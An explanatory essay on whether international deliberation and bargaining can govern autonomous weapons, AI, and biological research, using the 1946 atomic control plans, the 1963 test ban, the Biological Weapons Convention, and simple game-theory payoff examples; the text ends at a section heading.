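# Can international deliberation guide decisions about AI in war, government and biology?

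## The decisions at stake, and what deliberation between states can change

International deliberation is discussion across borders in which people give reasons and may change their view of what is true or right. Participants may be diplomats, scientists or citizens chosen by lot, speaking for a government or only for themselves. States have long used such discussion, mixed with harder forms of negotiation, to write rules on weapons, human rights and medicine. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) and biology now raise further questions that no state can settle alone, because a state gains little by holding back if its rivals do not.

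One of these decisions is whether a weapon may choose a human target. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its operator may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The law of war already requires whoever uses such a weapon to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Tests could in principle show whether a machine can meet those duties. Even if the tests went well, many people would still hold that no machine should decide to kill a person, while others would answer that the right weapon is whichever one kills the fewest civilians, and more data will not settle that disagreement. A ban would also require a country with few soldiers and a hostile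 neighbour to give up more than a country with a large army.

Armed machines also matter inside borders. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers or police willing to do it, and they sometimes refuse. If robots can replace them, that protection is lost, and a legislature has to decide what should take its place, such as a requirement that the machines refuse unlawful orders or a rule that splits control of them among several offices. The factual question is whether engineers can build in a refusal that a determined government cannot quietly remove. The moral question, which is an old one, is how far citizens should be able to resist a government they elected. The distributive question is who holds power at home, but it also belongs in international talks, because a government that limits its own automated forces will ask what its neighbours' forces can do. In *Preparing for the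 Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) lists takeover by whichever humans control superintelligent AI among the dangers ahead, and wants institutions that guard against concentrated power in place before such AI exists.

In biology, the decision may be whether to allow a single line of experiments. For example, a laboratory might propose to alter an influenza virus so that it spreads more easily among mammals, hoping to learn which natural strains warrant a vaccine. Virologists can better estimate how likely the virus is to escape and whether the results would help vaccine makers more than an attacker, but they may still disagree about how much risk a few researchers may impose on everyone else for work that might save lives. The laboratory's country would get the credit and perhaps the patents, but other countries would share the risk of an outbreak.

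Negotiators benefit from knowing exactly what they disagree about. Two governments that disagree about a sensor's accuracy can commission a test. A test will not help if they agree about the sensor but each wants the larger share of the advantage.

### Arguing to find out and arguing to win

Unlike deliberation, bargaining leaves the parties' aims fixed while they exchange concessions, threats and promises. A government that offers to scrap one missile if its rival scraps another is bargaining, and the rival needs to judge only whether the offer is credible. A government that objects that the missile breaks a treaty both have signed is appealing to an authority outside the two of them. In *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations*, the political scientists Ulbert, Risse and Müller (2004) treat this outside authority, which may be a treaty, a scientific finding or an audience, as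 the structural feature that distinguishes arguing from bargaining. A successful argument changes what at least one side wants.

Scholars of international relations have disagreed since the 1990s about whether states ever argue to find out what is true or right, and not merely to win. Risse brought a German debate on this question to English-speaking readers in his essay "Let's Argue!" (2000). He granted that governments often calculate how to get what they already want, and often follow the rules expected of a respectable state. But he claimed that they sometimes test each other's claims about facts and norms, and are prepared to lose the argument. He thought this most likely where governments are unsure of their own interests or know little about the situation, which fairly describes governments facing a new technology.

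His main example from diplomacy is the 1990 settlement that let a united Germany stay in NATO. Soviet leaders began the talks convinced that a neutral Germany would suit them best. At a summit at the end of May, President George H. W. Bush shifted his argument from security to a principle both governments had endorsed, that a nation may choose its own alliance. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed during the meeting, which stunned his delegation.

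Realists, who explain what states do by power and self-interest, read the period differently. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argued from newly released sources that changes in world production had put far more pressure on Soviet foreign policy in the 1980s than earlier writers had thought. The political scientist Robert English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence*, objected that they had favoured material causes and neglected the reformers around Gorbachev; they answered that he had misunderstood their research design. Both the economic pressure and the reformers may well have mattered. Economic weakness explains why Moscow had to concede something, but it explains less well why Moscow conceded this, at that meeting, when it still had some 300,000 troops in East Germany to trade with. It is still hard to tell whether Moscow was persuaded or simply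 gave in, because American leaders did not change their minds about the outcome they wanted and the stronger side's argument prevailed.

A more general realist reply is that moral and legal talk can persist among states that care nothing for morality or law. Goldsmith and Posner (2002), in *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations*, used models of signalling to argue this against critics who had said that purely selfish states would not bother with such talk because nobody would believe it. On their account, governments talk to avoid looking unstable or hostile, and to coordinate where that benefits them, and moral vocabulary suits both purposes. If they are right, the fact that a speech gives reasons does not prove that anyone is being persuaded.

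Better evidence has to come from cases where argument and power favour different outcomes. Ulbert and colleagues looked for results that the more powerful parties had opposed, and for government concessions that no outside event could explain. They studied talks among many states on subjects including landmines, child labour, climate and the International Criminal Court. They regarded these as hard cases for argument, since diplomats arrive with instructions to advance a national interest. Pure argument was as rare as pure bargaining. Even negotiators who only wanted to win had to answer objections, because a delegation that kept repeating itself had little influence on the talks. In several cases, powerful states moved towards the arguments of weaker ones. At a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a diplomat from a nuclear-armed state lost his case when he seemed to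 question the treaty's duty to disarm.

In the climate talks, negotiators could not agree on how to divide gains and losses until they had settled by argument what a fair share was. The researchers had expected argument to shape common rules and bargaining to decide the division. So reasons can influence how gains and losses are divided, even if bargaining dominates by the end.

This is only moderately good evidence that reasons can persuade states. Four of the eight cases had no written records, many participants could not remember who had argued what, and the researchers did not examine whether states later complied.

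### What trust can do, and what it cannot

A government may accept every argument for restraint and still race because it expects its rival to race. An example shows when talks can help. Two states each choose whether to race to build a dangerous technology or hold back. The numbers measure how good each result is for one state, and the other state faces the same choice with the same numbers.

| | The other side restrains itself | The other side races |
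|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 4 to each, to mutual racing, which is worth 2. Let *p* be the probability, in one state's estimate, that the other will restrain itself. Restraint brings 4 if the other state restrains itself and 0 if it does not, so it is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* is above 2/3.

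At *p* = 0.5, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so the state races. At *p* = 0.8, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the state restrains itself, even though neither its values nor the technology has changed. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side prefers joint restraint but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to do so. Even the wholly selfish states that Goldsmith and Posner describe would have good reason to talk in such a game.

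Talk can change behaviour even when it has no direct effect on payoffs, at least in a laboratory. In Tingley and Walter's *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, people played a game in which a defender tries to keep a rival from entering. Such threats deterred opponents in the early rounds, and defenders became more eager to fight after making them. Promises of restraint are harder to believe. In the table, a state that secretly means to race gets 3 if the other side restrains itself and only 2 if it does not, so it would make the same promise as an honest state. To get from 0.5 to 0.8, talks need to produce something that a cheat would find hard to imitate, such as access to laboratories or a record of keeping promises when breaking them would have been advantageous.

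Suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner would gain a decisive military lead. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint is better only if 4*p* > 2 + 3*p*, which is impossible because *p* is a probability and would have to be above 2. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing, 5 against 4, so both race and get 2 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't get the two states out of it unless something also lowers the payoff from racing alone.

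A penalty can do that. If it reliably takes 2 from the cheat's payoff, the payoff falls back to 3 and the assurance game is restored. Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, can do it too. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of exposing a secret race early enough for the other side to join it, so that both get 2. Racing alone now yields 3.5 on average. Restraining alone yields 1 instead of 0, because the honest state has some protection against being left behind. Restraint is then the better choice when *p* is above 2/3, as in the first game. If the inspectors' chance of success is four in five, *p* only has to be above about 0.22. Good inspection reduces the trust that an agreement needs, but some is still necessary.

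Deliberation can also change the estimated payoffs, including the 5. If scientists convinced both governments that the winner of a race would probably lose control of what it had built, that estimate would fall, and so would the temptation to race. Both governments would have to be convinced, because if only one came to believe in the danger, it would face a rival that still saw a prize worth 5.

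### Who can block a decision, and what a text obliges states to do

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting arms such as mines and blinding lasers, decide by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no participating state objects. In October 2026, 163 states in a United Nations General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The CCW parties met in Geneva the next month but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because a few objections were enough to block it, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

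Campaigners had expected this. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a statement issued before the meeting, Human Rights Watch and two other groups complained that some states had used the consensus rule to block progress. The rule still has the advantage that if a text passes without objection, the states with the most advanced arms, whose restraint matters most, have at least accepted it. But consensus also removes much of the pressure to argue well, because only a delegation that wants to shape a text has to answer objections, and one that wants no text can repeat itself until time runs out.

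Governments that lose patience with a forum that requires consensus can move the subject to another one. As Ulbert and colleagues recount, a change of setting in the landmine talks let campaigning organisations in, which made it easier to treat mines as a humanitarian problem instead of a purely military one. In the talks on the International Criminal Court, the American delegation argued inconsistently, lost the trust of the others and ended up isolated, and the treaty passed anyway. But a treaty does not bind a state that declines to join it. Abandoning the consensus rule tends to produce a stronger treaty that fewer of the most powerful states join.

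A binding instrument, such as a treaty or a protocol added to one, creates legal duties for the states that join it, while a non-binding declaration, guideline or set of principles does not. The Geneva conference postponed the choice between them. A group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). How much the choice matters depends on the game. Where racing alone has a payoff of 3, a public declaration backed by visible conduct might give states enough confidence that others will hold back. Where the payoff is 5, a treaty without inspections or penalties reduces the temptation to race only slightly, through the harm a breach does to a state's reputation.

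### Four questions, and the problem of time

Deliberation on such a matter can therefore fail at several points, and judging it fairly means answering four questions. Did reasons change anyone's position, or did the stronger side get its way? What did the participants decide, and in what form? Did the states or people who could have defected comply? Did the decision come before the technology was in use?

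AI bears most directly on the last of these. MacAskill expects that AI able to do research could bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. He asks what the last century would have been like at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision within a single day would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". People would still think and meet at the old pace even though machines may speed up research. CCW review conferences take place every five years, so at ten times the speed, fifty years' worth of new weapons would arrive between one and the next. Some philosophers hope for a long reflection, a period in which humanity works out what it values before it takes irreversible steps, but somebody would first have to secure the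 time for it.

Change may come more slowly than MacAskill forecasts, but delay would still make autonomous weapons harder to ban. Human Rights Watch and its partners pressed states to open negotiations before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. A government that has not yet bought a weapon gives up only the option of buying it when it accepts a ban. Once its army has trained with the weapon and planned around it, the same ban means disarming, and the officers who would have to disarm will have a say in the decision.

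## Nuclear weapons: the failed plan of 1946 and the test ban of 1963

In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, so a general ban would have disarmed only that country. The American government had still promised, with Britain and Canada, to seek international control of atomic energy. In January the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out the terms, and the Americans needed a plan to present to it.

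Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the task to a committee under Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The committee handed the drafting to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the group. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. The five worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks, visiting the bomb plants and questioning scientists and geologists.

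Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They recalled that they were far apart at the start and expected only to list some options with their strengths and limits. After a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan, which none of them had started with. They thought others who studied the facts in the same way would reach the same view. This was deliberation by the standard of people changing their minds for reasons. But it was an easy case, because all five were Americans and none of them had to answer to a government that feared American bombs.

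### From inspection to ownership

The consultants began with the idea that most people had in 1945: a treaty would outlaw atomic bombs and inspectors would look for cheating. They gave it up because most of the steps toward producing nuclear power are also steps toward building a bomb. A reactor that makes plutonium is useful for both, so an inspector who finds one running lawfully has to establish what its owner intends to do with the plutonium.

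Inspection would also have been very difficult in practice. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Able engineers would not want the job, and Barnard and colleagues feared it would attract the sort of men who had once joined Prohibition squads. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Governments that suspected each other of cheating would also have a reason to cheat themselves.

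So the consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. A national uranium mine would then be illegal whatever its purpose, so finding one would be a clear warning. Barnard and colleagues argued that it is much easier to discover a banned operation than to find out whether a lawful one is being run unlawfully. Running the industry would also keep the Authority's staff among the leading experts in the field, so they could recognise a new way to make a bomb.

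The plan relied on uranium being the only material found in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction by itself, and on rich ores occurring in few places. Thorium is dangerous only in the hands of someone who already has uranium. The consultants admitted that control would be far harder if atomic energy could be produced from clay or iron.

The consultants left a good deal in national hands, including radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors, and power reactors that burned "denatured" fuel, treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. Denaturing was the weakest technical part of the plan, and the consultants themselves warned that better methods might make denatured material usable. Questions about it came up so quickly after publication that Groves assembled a group of leading bomb-project scientists to assess it, according to an April 1946 press release reproduced in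 the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

The Authority also could not physically stop a determined government from seizing the plants on its soil. The consultants wanted plants and stockpiles spread among countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others could respond. They estimated that a state that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress. The Authority's ownership of the plants would therefore reduce the reward for cheating without removing it, as the inspectors do in the previous section's payoff example.

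### Baruch's penalties and Gromyko's ban

The plan still lacked a timetable. The consultants had wanted to leave it to the negotiations, because they thought an opening offer shouldn't express distrust of other countries. Acheson's committee overruled them. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so a transfer in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. In the final text, the Authority takes over raw materials first, then industrial plants, and explosives last. American know-how would pass to it in the same order. The United States could go on making bombs until its own government decided otherwise, and if the scheme collapsed halfway, the United States would still be ahead. This could reassure Americans, but a Soviet official could read it as a promise that his country would stay behind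 throughout a process with no end date.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. The members of Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups declined to continue working under him. Baruch kept most of their plan but thought that warning of a violation would be of little use without punishment. The consultants had not addressed enforcement, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy.

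In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch listed the offences that deserved "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". They included holding a bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's property and obstructing its work. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a punishment, but Baruch wanted no veto in this field. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining knowledge only once the control system was working and the penalties were set.

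Wu recounts that both groups of American advisers had unanimously opposed the penalties because they thought them unworkable. Lilienthal conceded that his plan was only a warning device, but he did not believe absolute security was possible. His argument was the stronger one. Punishing a great power for building atomic bombs means war or the threat of war. Governments willing to fight would hardly need the Council's permission, and a vote would not make unwilling governments fight. The demand was also awkward for an American to make, because the United States had strongly supported the veto when the Charter was drafted. It would not let others send American forces to war without its consent.

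Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with the steps in the opposite order. States would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months. A system of control would follow, but he gave few details about it. He refused any change to the veto. In July he told a committee that inspection was overrated and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. He did accept that the Security Council might impose sanctions on violators, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported at the time, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed them there.

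Each side's proposal would have required the other to take the first risk. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building some. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviets open their territory and surrender their uranium while the United States still had its bombs. That July, Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

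In the autumn a scientific committee of the commission set politics aside and considered whether control was technically possible. It found nothing in the available facts to suggest that control was impossible, although the Soviet member called the findings hypothetical because the Americans had released so little information. The findings did not affect the outcome. At the end of December the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote had no practical effect. The commission issued two more reports, and in the second, in May 1948, it admitted that it had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

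### Whether better terms could have saved the plan

The simplest explanation is that Stalin had already decided to have the bomb. The historian David Holloway set out the evidence from Stalin's papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Stalin began a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In Holloway's reading, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the Americans any political advantage from their monopoly, so they needed a respectable alternative to the American plan. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew Truman would not give up his. This recollection is weaker evidence than an order from 1946, but it is consistent with when the Soviet programme began.

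The same papers contain one case in which criticism changed the Soviet position. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control, and he suggested adding a call for permanent inspection bodies. Stalin agreed within two days. The criticism changed the text but apparently little else. Ulbert and colleagues found the same pressure to answer objections in later negotiations. According to Wu, the Soviets later offered periodic visits to declared plants, but they would not accept inspectors permanently in the country, and their offer included almost nothing about hidden sites, where any cheating would take place.

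The American monopoly explains the plan's failure better than Stalin's character does. A government facing a rival with atomic bombs has good reason to want its own, whatever its ideology, and Stalin's crash programme began in the month Hiroshima was bombed. The plan's timetable gave him no reason to stop. In the talks of 1947, the Americans would say only that the bombs should be eliminated once safeguards made every participating state secure. The two sides also could not agree on what destroying a bomb meant. The Americans wanted its nuclear fuel put under control, and the Soviets would not discuss control apart from destruction. Nobody offered a firm date for eliminating the bombs or an immediate halt to American production, so it is impossible to know whether either would have changed Stalin's mind, though his crash programme makes it unlikely.

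Baruch's terms probably mattered least. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who worked on these negotiations, thought the fight over the veto let the Soviets oppose the plan for the wrong reason and avoid its substance. He also pointed to a Soviet amendment of 1947 that accepted majority votes within the control body "in appropriate cases", an opening the Americans failed to explore. But Gromyko objected just as strongly to international ownership, which he called "thoroughly vicious". Without the veto clause, he would have had to say so sooner and the Soviet government would have looked worse, but it would still have had a bomb by 1949 or soon after.

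### A smaller question: the test ban

Governments returned to nuclear arms control in the 1950s with the narrower aim of stopping weapons tests. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Fallout gave people far from any battlefield a personal reason to want testing stopped. A halt would also slow the arms race without requiring any country to give up weapons, so governments would not have to agree on who should disarm first.

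Scientists from the two blocs had also begun to meet. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto calling on scientists to confer about the danger of nuclear war, and in July 1957 twenty-two of them met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences, named after the village, became the best-known example of unofficial dialogue, in which scientists or former officials of rival states talk without representing their governments. Participants could try out ideas without committing anyone to them, although the Soviet members needed their government's permission to attend.

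In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva at their governments' request to determine whether violations of a test ban could be detected. After seven weeks they agreed on a network of some 170 control posts on land and about ten ships, which would detect explosions in the air fairly easily. Underground tests were harder to identify because the tremor from a small one can look like an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The three nuclear powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, opened treaty negotiations that autumn and stopped testing while they talked.

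The agreement did not last long. American scientists analysed new underground tests and concluded that the network would confuse far more explosions with earthquakes than the Geneva experts had assumed. Others calculated that a country could muffle a secret test by setting it off in a large cavity. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were looking for a way out. When experts met again at the end of 1959, they disagreed over how to read the seismic data.

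Even if the two sides had agreed on all the data, their main dispute, over the number of inspections, would have remained. Seismologists can estimate how many suspicious tremors a network will record in a year, but how many of them inspectors must visit depends on how much risk of undetected cheating one government will accept and how many foreigners the other will admit. Many Americans thought a low quota would invite cheating. Soviet leaders saw inspection as a cover for spying, and they had real secrets to protect, including how few long-range missiles they had around 1960. By early 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand from twenty visits a year to about seven or eight, and the Soviets offered three.

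Unofficial contacts both helped and harmed the test ban talks. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations that would reduce the need for on-site inspections, and the Soviet government accepted a few of them in principle. But Nikita Khrushchev also believed that Americans had told him in private conversations that three inspections would be enough, and he felt cheated when the official number was higher. Informal talks are useful because they bind nobody, but for the same reason a leader can badly misjudge what he hears in them.

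The three governments reached a deal by leaving out underground tests, on which they could not agree. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could watch for violations from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. As the consultants of 1946 had wanted, observers do not have to guess at intentions, because any nuclear explosion in the air is a breach whatever its purpose.

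The signatories did stop testing in the atmosphere. France and China, which had not signed, continued until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The American and Soviet laboratories carried out more tests underground after the treaty than in all the years before it. The treaty came after both countries had developed the hydrogen bomb. It reduced fallout but did little to limit the weapons themselves.

### How much the experts taught

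In "The Emergence of Cooperation" (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that a community of American scientists and strategists worked out the theory of arms control around 1960. Its central idea was that enemies share an interest in making a surprise attack less tempting. Members of the community took the idea into the Kennedy administration, and contacts such as the Pugwash conferences helped carry it to the Soviet Union. In Adler's account, this led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the two powers limited their missile defences, reasoning that a good shield would push the other side to build more missiles.

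This view has some merit, because few people find it obvious that a country is safer without a missile defence. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, heatedly rejected that argument when American leaders made it to him in June 1967, yet five years later his government signed a treaty based on it. In between, though, the United States had begun building its own missile defence with better technology. The Soviet government would have wanted to stop a race it expected to lose even if nobody had changed its mind about defence. It also kept adding offensive missiles through the 1970s, which suggests that it hadn't fully accepted the argument.

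The test ban is even less favourable to Adler. Western governments had offered a ban that exempted underground tests several times before 1963, and the Soviets had refused. The Cuban missile crisis then frightened both leaderships in October 1962, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China made an understanding with the West more attractive to him. These changes, rather than any scientific discovery in 1963, explain why the Soviets accepted that year. Scientists had shown which ban could be checked from a distance, which gave the politicians a treaty to sign once they wanted one.

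### Inspection after all, and the comparison with AI

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 adopted the arrangement that Lilienthal's group had rejected. States keep their own reactors and enrichment plants, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep theirs but must negotiate disarmament, and the other members promise not to acquire any. Barnard and colleagues had thought safety hopeless if nations ran dangerous plants themselves. That was too pessimistic, since only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could build them. But they had foreseen where inspection would fail. Iraq ran a secret programme beside its inspected sites until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.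 Inspection has worked well among governments that were content to go without the bomb as long as their neighbours did, as in the assurance game of the previous section.

People who want international control of AI often cite these precedents, and the reasoning of 1946 offers a fair way to judge the comparison. The plan from Lilienthal's group depended on a scarce material, uranium. AI is similar to the extent that its nearest equivalent, the advanced computer chip, is also scarce, since only a handful of factories can make it. Companies train the most capable models on very large numbers of these chips, in data centres that are hard to hide.

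Beyond that, the comparison is weaker. Counting chips doesn't measure how skilfully a developer uses them, and as methods improve, a developer needs fewer chips for the same result. A threshold set in one year may therefore be too high a few years later. The consultants also expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, but they could draw it using physical quantities, such as the amount of undenatured fuel in a reactor. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that serves a harmless product. A finished model is also a file, so a thief can copy it without anything going missing from a stockpile.

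Transferring ownership to an international body would also be harder for AI. In 1946 the American government owned the bombs, the plants and the secrets, and could in principle have handed them over. Private companies with shareholders and customers in many countries build most advanced AI, so a government would have to take control of it before giving it away. Such a plan would also revive the dispute over the order of steps, because the leading country would want the controls to work before it gave up its advantage.

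Nobody has yet found an AI equivalent of the more modest solution of 1963. A similar treaty would have to ban a dangerous activity that outsiders can recognise without entering the building. Satellites can detect a data centre and measure the heat it gives off, but they cannot show what it computes. A treaty on training AI models would therefore have to give inspectors access to the machines or their records, and governments would again have to agree on how many visits to allow.

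## Biological weapons: a ban without verification

In 1972 governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. They could agree to this partly because the United States had already given up its biological weapons without asking for anything in return.

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its stock of biological weapons and limit its research to defence. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. A review by his officials had found little military use for the weapons. They act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the troops who release them, and American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also argued to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that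 germs could become a cheap means of mass killing, and that a country with nuclear weapons had no interest in showing poorer ones how to make germ weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the capability, but Nixon overruled them. A humane gesture was also useful to him while critics were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

Reasoning did change American policy on biological weapons, but the reasoning was that the weapons were worth very little, even if the Soviet Union kept its own. A state that believes this does best by going without them whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to trust or inspect its rival.

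The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up the means of delivering them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned their use in war. The ban applies however an agent is made, so it needed no amendment when genetic engineering arrived. But legality depends on purpose, so the same culture of bacteria may be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a munitions plant. The American consultants of 1946 had warned against rules that depend on purpose.

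The Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors, and the United States doubted that inspectors could find a biological weapons programme. A British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. The final text instead sends complaints to the Security Council, where permanent members have a veto.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. From about 1973 it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, an explanation that Meselson and some other Western scientists found plausible for years. In the early 1990s Meselson was able to lead a team to Sverdlovsk, which mapped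 where the victims had been and found that most had been downwind of the site on a single day. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute, had defected to Britain and described the network. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty.

The moral norm had some influence even on the Soviet government, which would not have maintained cover stories for twenty years if it cared nothing for the norm. But the norm only made exposure embarrassing, and exposure was unlikely without inspectors.

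Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick. He had reason to excuse himself, but the claim is credible. The Americans had destroyed their stock by 1973 and had no agreed way to prove it. Inspections might have shown the Soviets that the renunciation was real, as well as exposing Soviet cheating.

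Germ weapons have still not spread as widely as many people feared. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has reported from the convention's meetings since 2006, gives the BWC much of the credit. That may be right, though governments that shared the American low opinion of these weapons' usefulness would have avoided them even without a treaty.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

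After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Western troops feared Iraqi germ weapons, the members asked a group of government experts whether verification was technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, examined 21 measures, including surveys of scientific publications, declarations, sampling and visits. It reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but that a combination of several could help. Governments still had to settle the number of visits, as with the test ban.

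From January 1995 an Ad Hoc Group open to all members worked on a legally binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had replaced a draft full of bracketed alternatives with a single text of about 200 pages. Each member would have made yearly declarations of its biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine factories and certain other sites. A new international organisation would have sent small teams to randomly chosen declared sites, mainly to encourage honest declarations. A member that suspected a breach could have asked for an explanation and then for an investigation. Investigating a facility would have required approval from a majority of the organisation's executive council. Hosts could have covered equipment or closed rooms to protect secrets.

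On 25 July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the text even with changes. He argued that the measures would do little to deter cheating and would not detect it, because a cheating state would leave its secret site off the list. He also argued that visits could reveal trade secrets and the weak points of American biodefence. His government also feared that the protocol would undermine export controls.

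Supporters, including most of America's allies, replied that nobody had promised to catch every violation. A government with a secret programme would have had to keep its declarations consistent, year after year, with evidence from visits, satellites and defectors. Hosts could protect their secrets much as chemical companies already did under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Americans had also helped to weaken the visits during the negotiations, before criticising them as inadequate.

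The earlier payoff example shows why both sides had a point. Suppose inspectors have a one in four chance of exposing a secret race in time for the other side to join it. If racing alone is worth 3, a state will hold back when it thinks the chance of its rival's restraint is above about 0.55, compared with 0.67 without inspectors. If racing alone is worth 5, the average payoff from trying it under inspection is 4.25, still more than the 4 from mutual restraint, so the state will race however much it trusts its rival. Weak inspections can therefore reassure states that are only mildly tempted, but they will not stop a determined cheat. Mahley was thinking of the determined cheat, and he was wrong to treat that as a reason to have no inspections at all, unless the secrets at risk were worth more than the reassurance.

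In September 2001 *The New York Times* described classified American biodefence projects, including work on a model of a germ bomb. Another government might well have seen them as a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended it. Some delegates had wanted to continue, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). They could have tried to continue without the United States, as governments had done on landmines, but their inspectors would have had no access to the world's largest biotechnology industry.

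### Why chemical weapons are easier to inspect

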